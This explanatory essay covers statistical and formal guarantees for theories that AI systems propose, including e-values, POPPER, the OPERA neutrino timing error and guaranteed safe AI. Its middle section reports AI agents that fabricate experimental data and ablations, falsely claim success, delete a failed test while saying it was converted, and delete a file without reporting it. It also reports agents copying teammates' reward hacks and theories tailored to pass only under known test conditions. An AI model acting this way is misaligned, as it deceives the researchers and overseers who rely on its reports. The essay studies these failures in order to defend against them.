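An ordinary p-value also depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give the example of a coin that lands heads twice, then tails, then heads five times. The p-value for the null hypothesis that the coin is fair is 0.035 if the plan was to toss it eight times, and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. The tosses are the same, so anyone who relies on the p-value has to trust the experimenter's account of the plan.

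Experimenters often check the p-value as the data come in, without a plan. Checking ten times at equal intervals raises the false-alarm rate of a standard 5% test to about 19%. Someone willing to continue indefinitely will typically reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang explain it as a bet in which a sceptic pays £1 for a ticket that pays out E pounds, where E depends on the data. If the null hypothesis is true, the ticket pays out at most £1 on average, so a large payout is evidence against the hypothesis.

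To test whether a coin is fair, the sceptic might bet that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each head then multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each tail by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the coin is fair, these factors average 1. After seven heads and one tail, a starting stake of £1 has become £1 × 1.5⁷ × 0.5, or about £8.54, whatever the plan for stopping was.

By Ville's inequality, if a running e-value starts at 1 and the null hypothesis is true, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

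Suppose the sceptic quits on reaching £20. If the bets are fair and the sceptic can never owe money, no rule for quitting can make the average final amount exceed £1. The chance of reaching £20 can therefore be at most 5%, because if it were higher, those wins alone would bring the average above £1, with no negative amounts to offset them.

An experimenter can therefore check the result after every observation and stop when it reaches £20. If the result is promising but too small, such as £8.54, another laboratory can take over and continue multiplying from there. The experimenters still have to report all their data, because no method can correct for tosses that someone secretly threw away.

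The threshold 1/α is stricter than necessary if the experimenter commits to a maximum number of observations, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds for this case. Even with the usual thresholds, stopping early can save data. The best fixed-length test needs 280 tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. In simulations by Ramdas and Wang, a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction needed about 139 tosses on average.

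### An old law against a new one

Suppose an instrument's readings have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and a new law predicts a value 0.5σ higher than the old law does. The old law is the null hypothesis. If a reading is z standard deviations above the old law's prediction, it multiplies the e-value by

exp(0.5z − 0.125)

which is the probability density of that reading under the new law divided by its density under the old one. A reading exactly at the old law's prediction multiplies the e-value by 0.88, and one exactly at the new law's prediction multiplies it by 1.13. If the old law is true, the factors average exactly 1.

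If the new law is true, z averages 0.5, so the natural logarithm of the e-value grows by an average of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.125 nats per observation. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching 20 takes about 24 observations. Particle physicists traditionally require "five sigma" for a discovery, a false-alarm chance of about one in 3.5 million. The logarithm of 3.5 million is about 15.1, so reaching an e-value that high takes about 120 observations, only five times as many for a standard about 170,000 times as strict.

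Similar laws are much harder to tell apart, because the growth per observation is half the square of the difference between their predictions, measured in units of σ. If the predictions differ by 0.01σ, reaching 20 takes about 60,000 observations.

Rejecting the old law does not establish the new one. Suppose both are wrong and the true value is 2σ above the old law's prediction. The logarithm of the e-value then grows by 0.5 × 2 − 0.125 = 0.875 per observation, seven times as fast as when the new law is true. The e-value would typically pass 20 after about four observations, even though the new law's prediction is off by 1.5σ. An instrument that reads 0.5σ too high would produce the same evidence as a true new law.

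To test the new law, scientists must now make it the null hypothesis and bet against it. In the example, a bet on higher readings would soon give strong evidence against it. If the new law passes, the test has counted against only the rivals that predict noticeably different readings, and there are always others that fit the same data.

### Formulas chosen after seeing the data

Sometimes the search for a formula uses all the data, leaving none to test it on. The formula's error on those data is then probably too low, because the search favours formulas that fit chance features of the sample. But if the formula is short, there is a limit to how misleading the fit can be.

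Give each prediction a loss between 0 and 1, for example 0 if it falls within some tolerance and 1 if it does not. The observed error is the average loss on n independent samples, and the true error is the expected loss on a new case from the same source. The limit follows in three steps:

1. For a formula fixed in advance, the chance that the true and observed errors differ by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a classical result that *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) states in a general form.
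2. There are at most 2ᴸ formulas of L bits. The chance that at least one of them has such a gap is therefore at most 2ᴸ × 2 exp(−2nε²).
3. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives the description-length bound.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every formula of L bits is at most

√((L ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

For 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

| Formula | Largest gap |
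|---|---|
| fixed before the data, any length | 0.014 |
| 100 bits, chosen after seeing the data | 0.060 |
| a million bits, chosen after seeing the data | 5.9 |

If a 100-bit formula fails on 2% of the samples, its true failure rate is at most about 8%. The last row gives no information, because two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. A million-bit model would need about 95 million samples to get the same bound as the 100-bit formula.

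The bound covers all 100-bit formulas at once, so it holds even if the proposer tried any number of them and concealed the failures. But the code for writing formulas as bits must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the proposer could invent a code in which its chosen formula takes a single bit.

A hundred bits is enough to write down many laws of physics. For example, AI-Descartes's approximate version of Kepler's third law, √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)), takes about 60 bits if we use five bits for each of its nine symbols and 14 bits for the four digits of the constant.

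The bound therefore favours short, explicit theories. There are few short formulas, so it is less likely that any of them fits well by luck, and this holds whether or not the laws of nature tend to be simple. There are so many possible million-bit models that it is no surprise when one fits 10,000 samples well.

This handicap disappears with fresh data. A million-bit model fixed in advance gets the same bound of 0.014 as a short formula. Even with only 10,000 samples in total, searching with half and testing on the other half is usually better, and gives a bound of 0.019 for a formula of any length.

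Other bounds can apply to large models without fresh data. Some use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. It can be small even for an infinite family, where a bound based on the number of formulas is useless. But all these bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the samples, so samples from clocks moving at walking pace guarantee nothing about a clock moving at a third of the speed of light.

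### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use e-values in a system called POPPER, after Karl Popper. Language models in this system test hypotheses written in ordinary English. One example is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein in the immune system. The null hypothesis is that it does not. POPPER works in rounds:

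1. A design agent proposes a consequence of the null hypothesis to test. It sees the names of the available tables and columns, but not the data in them.
2. Another language model judges whether the consequence really follows from the null hypothesis, and rejects the proposal if the link is weak.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code for the test, and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running total. It stops when the total reaches 1/α or the budget of tests runs out.

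In the ZAP70 example, the formula e = 0.5/√p converts each p-value to an e-value. The result is a valid e-value because it averages 1 when p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The three tests that worked gave p-values of 1, 0.0088 and 0.00047, which become e-values of 0.5, 5.3 and 23. A fourth test produced no result and seems to have counted as p = 1. The product of the four e-values was 30.8, above the 10 needed for α = 0.1.

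Huang and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most α under three assumptions. First, every consequence tested must follow from the null hypothesis. Second, each e-value must be valid given the data already used, and the agents must not have been trained on the data. Third, the decision to stop must depend only on the results so far.

They tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune protein. To create cases in which the null hypothesis was true, they shuffled the columns of the data. The target for false alarms was 10%:

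| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False alarms without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| False alarms with a classical way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| True hypotheses that POPPER confirmed | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Nine computational biologists, who all had doctorates or were working towards them, tested some of the interleukin-2 hypotheses. Their error rates and success rates were similar to POPPER's, but with only nine people the study could have missed a sizeable difference. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

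These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-alarm rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 78%, while with OpenAI's o1 it was 3%. The theorem allows at most 10% for any model, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed with Haiku. Besides proposing tests, the language models in POPPER do work that belongs to a checker. They judge which consequences follow from the null hypothesis and calculate the p-values, so the guarantee depends on how well they do both.

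The first assumption is particularly hard to satisfy. The second test for ZAP70 looked for a correlation across tissues between the activity of ZAP70 and that of genes linked to interleukin-2. But two genes active in the same immune cells will be correlated across tissues even if neither regulates the other. A correlation can therefore lead POPPER to reject a null hypothesis that is true. The measured false-alarm rates would not reflect this mistake, because shuffling the data removes this kind of correlation along with real effects.

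Three of the researchers rated 90 of the proposed tests and judged that 77% had a strong logical link to the hypothesis. The figure from POPPER's own relevance checker was 85%. The most common reason for failure overall was a misinterpreted p-value (36%).

### Taking the test away from the language model

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, observes that these systems can now compute p-values but cannot reliably judge whether a test is appropriate. In Sargsyan's system, a fixed program instead chooses the statistical test, calculates the p-value and applies LORD, while the language model only writes code for the improvement it proposes.

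The fixed program must still contain a valid test, and at first it did not. The original test compared two classifiers on thirty overlapping portions of the same data and treated the results as independent. When the null hypothesis was true, the test rejected it 37% of the time instead of 5%. It also reported three discoveries among five proposed improvements to a program that classifies wines, all with p-values below 0.0001. A valid test on separate data found none, and its smallest p-value was 0.125. With a larger dataset, the valid test detected all three real improvements and neither of two sham ones.

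LORD could not have prevented the three dubious discoveries, because it takes the p-values as given. Smaller errors in p-values also matter, since they can accumulate. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) analyses tests whose p-values are only approximately valid. If no e-value can exceed M, and the probability of any event involving a p-value is off by at most ε, an e-value can average up to 1 + Mε under the null hypothesis. After T tests, the limit on the false-alarm rate rises from α to α(1 + Mε)ᵀ. With M = 10, ε = 0.01 and ten tests, a 5% limit becomes 13%.

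*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) places itself in the same line of work as POPPER, but aims to control the proportion of false findings across many hypotheses. It notes that research on AI scientists has not systematically assessed how reliable their findings are.

### What a proof assistant can check about a test

The theorems behind these guarantees are ordinary mathematics, so a kernel can check them. *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem* (2014) presented an Isabelle proof of that theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Coretto's *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) reports that Lean's library, Mathlib, had a proof by October 2026. Ville's inequality rests on martingales, the mathematical form of fair games. Both Isabelle and Lean have libraries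 about martingales, and *A Formalization of Martingales in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) compares the two result by result.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) proves one of the bounds for infinite families. It also describes Bagnall and Stewart's 2019 Rocq proof of a bound for any finite set of formulas. That result is essentially the description-length bound when applied to the 2ᴸ formulas of L bits.

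AI has sped up this work. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) designed proofs about statistical learning and had AI agents fill in the details in Lean. Coretto lists three general statistics libraries that appeared in 2026. One, Statlib, covers e-values. Another, StatLean, declares 44 axioms, most of them standard results it leaves unproved.

Coretto also formalized five classical results and found that one familiar argument skips a step. The law of large numbers states that, for each fixed value of a parameter, an average approaches its expected value as the data grow. Textbook proofs sometimes apply it to a value estimated from the data, which the law does not cover. For example, let fₙ(θ) equal 1 if θ = 1/n and 0 otherwise. For any fixed θ, fₙ(θ) eventually stays at 0, but if θ changes with n so that it always equals 1/n, fₙ(θ) is always 1. Known theorems repair the argument, so its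 conclusion stands. The description-length bound exists because, similarly, a guarantee for each fixed formula does not automatically cover one chosen to suit the data.

A proof assistant can check that a test has a certain error rate if the data meet certain conditions, but it cannot check that real data meet them. Sargsyan's Lean proof about LORD separates the two unusually clearly. It has four main premises, which the system secures in different ways:

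| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| p-values are valid when the null hypothesis is true | an assumption, backed by an experiment |
| each threshold depends only on earlier results | the design of the program, which rules out anything else |
| p-values for true null hypotheses are independent of earlier results | separate test data for each hypothesis |
| the thresholds stay within the error budget | machine-checked proofs |

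The last premise needed two proofs, one in Lean for exact numbers and one in a language called SPARK for the rounded numbers that computers use. Without a safety margin, rounding could make a threshold exceed the remaining budget by about 6 parts in 10¹⁷. When thresholds adapt to earlier discoveries, the Lean proofs establish only a slightly weaker form of control, and the full result still relies on a written proof from the original work on LORD.

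No proof supports the first premise, which is about how the data arise. Sargsyan tested it by running the valid test 4,000 times in simulations where the null hypothesis was true, and the test raised a false alarm 4.9% of the time. That is good evidence about the simulated data, but someone still has to judge whether measurements from a real experiment behave the same way.

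## What must still be trusted after a theory has passed its tests?

A statistical guarantee holds only if its premises are true, and some of those premises are about the world. The instruments must measure what scientists think they measure, the cases people care about must resemble the cases tested, and the data must be a true and complete record. If any of these premises fails, a theory can pass its test and still be wrong, even if every calculation was done correctly.

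### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

A measurement model is the set of assumptions that link an instrument's readings to the quantity a theory describes. In 2011, one wrong number in such a model made particles appear to travel faster than light.

Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos from a beam made at the CERN laboratory 730 km away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the neutrinos arrived 57.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have.

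The total uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was significant at 6.2 sigma. If neutrinos travel at the speed of light and the error estimates are right, chance would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 billion tries. That is a thousand times rarer than the five-sigma discovery standard requires.

The physicists kept the analysis blind, not looking at the answer until they had measured the distance and calibrated every link in the timing chain. A second statistical method gave 54.5 nanoseconds. The result also held when CERN shortened its proton pulses from 10,500 nanoseconds to three, which let the physicists match each neutrino to its own pulse. The 20 neutrinos measured this way arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average.

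All these results depended on the same clock signal. A GPS receiver on the surface sent the time to the detector's master clock through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The physicists had measured the delay in 2006 as 40,996 nanoseconds, so their measurement model was roughly

true arrival time = time on the underground clock + 40,996 ns + other corrections

The OPERA physicists put the uncertainty in the fibre delay at 1 nanosecond. When they measured the delay again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. A revised version of their paper attributes the difference to a badly connected cable. Too little light reached the receiver, so its slow electronics took longer to register each pulse. The underground clock was therefore 73 nanoseconds further behind than the physicists had assumed, and every neutrino seemed to arrive that much too early.

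A second fault worked mostly in the other direction. The master clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which made neutrinos appear up to 74 nanoseconds late, depending on the time since the clock's last reset. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos were about 6.5 nanoseconds early, which is less than the uncertainty.

To find out when the cable had come loose, physicists looked at muons from cosmic rays that had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. The difference between the two detectors' times jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. The fault had therefore affected all the neutrino data in the same way, so OPERA's neutrino timings alone could not have revealed it. More neutrinos would have reduced the statistical uncertainty without removing the 73-nanosecond error, making the evidence against Einstein look even stronger.

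As Duhem would have pointed out, the measured excess over the speed of light counted against relativity only if the rest of the timing chain was sound. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, had its own timing system. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records that ICARUS timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found that they travelled at the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's 15,223 because their timing did not depend on OPERA's cable.

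An AI system searching OPERA's data for a law could have found one in which neutrinos travel faster than light. That law would then have passed a test on fresh data from the same detector.

### Conditions nobody tested

In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star reached Earth so close in time to its light that the two speeds could differ by at most two parts in a billion. The excess over light speed that OPERA reported was about 12,000 times larger. But the star's neutrinos had energies of around 10 million electronvolts, while OPERA's averaged 17 billion. A law in which only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light would have fit both sets of measurements.

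Statistical guarantees have the same limitation, because they cover only cases from the same source as the tested ones.

Suppose someone proposes that water always contracts as it cools. A tester checks 10,000 samples of fresh water at random temperatures between 10°C and 90°C, and the law holds every time. The bound for a formula fixed in advance then gives 95% confidence that the law fails in at most 1.4% of cases in that range. But the law fails every time between freezing point and 4°C, where fresh water expands as it cools.

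If a fraction w of future cases come from outside the tested range, the overall failure rate is

(1 − w) × (failure rate inside) + w × (failure rate outside)

The test limits the failure rate only between 10°C and 90°C. If one case in ten comes from outside that range, the overall failure rate could be as high as 11%. Testing millions more samples inside the range would lower that limit only to 10%.

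The range also includes conditions that nobody thought to record. Suppose the tester used only tap water and amends the law to say that water expands as it cools below 4°C. The tester might never have listed salt as a condition, but ordinary seawater contracts until it freezes, so the amended law is wrong about most of the water on Earth.

### When the proposer also runs the experiment

OPERA's physicists reported their data honestly and asked others to look for mistakes. An AI system that proposes a theory may also run the experiment, write the analysis code and decide which results to report. Those roles would allow it to invent readings, let the test data influence the theory, or test 20 false hypotheses and report only one that passes. If those 20 tests are independent and use a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. In each case, the reported p-value would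 be invalid even if the arithmetic were right.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that tries to improve on an existing machine-learning paper and writes up the results. When an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. The developers then told the agent in capital letters not to invent data or results, but it still tended to do so unless they also gave it enough information about the real experiments.

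Agents also invent data when an experiment breaks down. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites studies of AI scientists' logs in which agents generated placeholder data when their code failed to run, then reported the results as if the analysis had worked.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews further cases. In one benchmark, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected. Another study recorded 114 integrity failures, mostly claims of work the agent never did or numbers that contradicted its own records. Two case studies from 2026 found that agents left out real results instead of inventing false ones. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none of the results had passed verification. These studies used different tasks and often older models, so their percentages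 are weak evidence of how often a current system misreports its work.

More recently, the security company Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

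The scenarios were not scientific experiments, and a model might cheat more or less often in a laboratory. But the range is so wide that nobody can assume an unfamiliar system is honest. Even a low rate makes some cheating likely over a long research programme. If each of 100 runs independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of cheating in at least one is 55%.

Cheating also occurs in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests.

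Asking an AI system about its conduct afterwards is a poor safeguard. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules and did not prompt any of them to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models broke the rules, and when asked later, they said that doing so was wrong less than half the time.

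A second AI system can check the first, but it may not be independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A checking agent should therefore receive the data and the question without the first agent's solution. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, AI reviewers also tend to give inflated scores to papers written by language models and to penalize statements that point out risks.

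### A dishonest prover and a dishonest theorist

If the checker is sound and the formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim, a dishonest prover cannot get a false claim accepted.

Let f be the true law and D the set of conditions under which anyone will test it. A dishonest theorist can propose a law g that agrees with f throughout D and differs from it elsewhere. Since f and g make identical predictions for every experiment in D, any test that uses only those experiments will accept g exactly as often as it accepts f. Collecting more data in D or demanding stronger evidence makes no difference.

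Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly contained software that recognized the conditions of an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. The claim that the cars met the legal limits was true in the laboratory, but on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The scheme came to light after researchers measured the exhaust while driving the cars.

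An honest theorist can also propose a law that fails somewhere, but a dishonest one can choose a law that fails only where the testers won't look. Suppose a law fails in 1% of possible conditions. If the testers pick 300 conditions at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If the theorist knows those 300 conditions in advance and has chosen the law to hold in all of them, the testers have no chance of finding one.

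A program that tries many theories and keeps whichever one passes can, without anyone intending it, end up with a law that works only under the test conditions, particularly if it can determine what those conditions are.

How much must still be trusted depends partly on the form of the theory. An exception is hard to hide in a short formula, because a reader can see it and ask why it is there. A neural network with billions of parameters could behave differently in some rare situation without anyone noticing. Deriving the law from accepted theory also leaves less room for deception, since any exception would have to come from one of the stated assumptions.

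### Taking the evidence out of the proposer's hands

Several remedies each remove the need to trust the proposer on a particular point. None covers every premise of a test, so they work best together.

**Data held by another party** stay fresh, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. But every score the holder releases reveals a little about the data. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a proposer submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set will typically score about 66%, even though the proposer knows none of the answers. The holder therefore has to limit the number of submissions or adjust the scores to account for it.

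**Registration in advance** means depositing the hypothesis, the analysis plan and the stopping rule with someone else before collecting the data. It stops a proposer from changing any of them to fit the results. *RIDAR* (2026), a paper on detecting misconduct by research agents, counts such changes as a separate offence and notes that disclosing a change made after the results does not make the new plan preregistered. The register has to be public, or a proposer could deposit 20 plans and mention only the one that worked. Registration also has to come before any trial runs, which is difficult to enforce when an AI system can run a simulation in seconds. And it does not help against a test that was biased from the start, which *RIDAR* calls "experiment design gaming".

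**Signed instrument records** make it harder to invent or alter readings. The instrument digitally signs each reading with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading has not changed since. If the instrument also numbers its readings, a gap in the sequence reveals a deletion. A signature cannot show that the right sample was in the instrument or that the instrument was working, so OPERA's clock readings could have carried valid signatures while the cable was loose.

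**Rerunnable code** and its data together resemble a certificate, because anyone can confirm that the reported numbers follow from the data without trusting the person who first calculated them. But published code may not reproduce the published results. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies that used language models, in which no study whose code ran could be fully reproduced. Rerunning the code also repeats any mistake in the method, such as the test in Sargsyan's system that treated overlapping data as independent.

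A record of every trial makes selective reporting easier to detect. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) required AI scientists to log each experiment under version control, so that what a system had tried could be compared with what it reported. The software that runs the experiments should write the log, because an agent that invents results can also invent log entries.

Tests chosen by someone else are the main defence against the dishonest theorist. The proposer commits to a theory first, and the tester then draws the conditions at random, so the proposer can't tailor the theory to the tests. However, random tests often miss rare failures. If a law fails in one condition out of 10,000, then 300 random tests have only a 3% chance of finding a failure. Testers should therefore also deliberately check extreme conditions and those where a failure would do the most harm.

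When other laboratories repeat an experiment with their own equipment, as with ICARUS, they can expose invented data and faulty instruments. But even honest laboratories cannot test a theory under conditions they cannot produce or observe.

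## Can proofs about a model of the world justify relying on an AI?

A proof can cover conditions that nobody can test, which is attractive when an AI system will act in situations its developers never produced. Several researchers have therefore proposed that powerful AI should act only with a proof that the action is safe, or at least a calculation of its risk. The proof has to be about a mathematical model of the world, so its value depends on how well the model matches the world.

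### Code that carries a proof

In proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, a program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose extending this to hardware, so that a drone or a DNA synthesis machine would carry out only commands that come with a valid proof.

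AI would find the algorithms, write the code and prove it correct. People would control the specification, with AI's help, and AI would not help write the proof checker. Users would then have to trust the specification, the checker and the hardware, but not the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the finished programs to be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. AI would instead extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

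In 2023 AI could not write such proofs reliably, but they correctly expected that it soon would. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page paper, which OpenAI's system formalized in 17 hours. A reader commented that the bottleneck is now the specification, which people still have to validate.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can make powerful AI safe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every system that satisfies the axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some system that satisfies the axioms must violate it, and a powerful AI could find the flaw. But that system need not be the real one. If the axioms leave out the lock on a door, we can't use them to prove that the door will stay shut, even if it is locked. The argument works for a computer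 that is completely described, but for a physical system, a missing proof may only mean that the description is incomplete.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the description of the world an explicit component. They define guaranteed safe AI as a system with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

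| Component | What it does | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|
| World model | describes how the AI's outputs could affect the world | it covers every effect that matters for safety |
| Safety specification | defines which effects are acceptable | it rules out everything people would consider harmful |
| Verifier | proves that the output meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it does not | its reasoning is sound |

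Suppose an AI controls a pump that fills an open water tank 100 cm deep. Each minute it proposes an amount u by which to raise the water level x. In the world model, the next level is x + u − d, where d is the amount people draw off. The model does not try to predict d and assumes only that it is never negative. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 cm. A gatekeeper program accepts a proposal only if x + u is at most 100, and Lean confirms that this is enough:

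```
theorem no_overflow (x u d : ℝ)
    (draw : 0 ≤ d) (gate : x + u ≤ 100) :
    x + u - d ≤ 100 := by
  linarith
```

The tactic `linarith` proves simple inequalities. The gatekeeper checks the condition `gate` every minute, so nobody has to trust the AI. But `draw` is an assumption about the world. If rain falls into the tank, d can be negative and the tank can overflow, even though the proof is correct.

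Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The weakest world models are simulators that nobody can inspect. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. Verifiers have eleven levels, from none to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three give what Dalrymple and colleagues consider strong guarantees.

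### What the proof leaves to evidence

Harm can occur while all the assumptions hold or after at least one has failed. The total risk therefore has a simple limit:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | assumptions hold) + P(assumptions fail)

A proof can make the first term zero. The second depends on evidence, as Fetzer argued in 1988 about programs running on real machines.

Suppose engineers test the assumptions in 3,000 independent trials and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. The 95% upper limit on the second term is therefore about 1 in 1,000. Lowering it to 1 in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

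The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that passes its tests before other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

Risk also builds up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for n steps should be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a system takes one step an hour and ε is 1 in 1,000, this bound is about 98% for a day but only 0.02% for a year. The real risk may be much lower, because a failed assumption often does no harm, but the proof no longer guarantees much. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down safely unless it passes verification again.

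### A compression program that Lean proved correct

Software should be the easiest case, because people write the rules it follows. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One theorem states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. (A program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the specification needs more than that.)

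*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on code it knew to be proved correct, and then asked Claude to look for bugs. Claude mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found two bugs elsewhere:

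- **In Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. Computers usually keep such numbers in 64 bits, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
- **In the code that opens zip archives.** A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. Nobody had proved anything about this code.

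The runtime bug broke an assumption behind the proofs, while the archive bug was outside the specification. Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) reports de Moura's remark that trusting a result proved in Lean requires trusting only the kernel. This is true of the theorem, but anyone who runs the program also relies on the runtime.

The runtime bug also shows why a low failure rate in random trials may not protect against an attacker. Only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of n make the sum wrap around, so a size picked at random would trigger the bug about once in 770 quadrillion tries. But an attacker can trigger it by writing one of those 24 numbers into a file.

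Even so, the proofs were worth having. Ordinary compression software has had memory errors for decades, and Claude found none in the part the proofs covered.

### Mars landers, viruses and people

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that nobody can build world models good enough for the AI threats that worry people most. Proofs cover only part of the risk even for a simpler problem, landing on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to check software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing. But about half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

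Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thinks that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating all of them for years. Scientists also lack the data, having mapped only tiny pieces of the brain in detail. For hardware, even if a proof shows that a DNA synthesis machine's design is safe, a buyer can't easily confirm that the physical machine matches that design.

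Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model has to be true but need not be exact. For example, it can give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, as long as the temperature does stay below that. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could let it into a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is an acceptable loss for the sake of safety. But it would miss other dangers, such as a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin.

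In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro proposes that the machine make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The proof then doesn't have to cover any biology. It only has to show that the machine makes approved sequences and nothing else, and people have to trust the board's judgement about what is harmless. This is more realistic than the AI envisioned in the 2023 paper, which would refuse to synthesize any design without a proof that the design was safe for humans.

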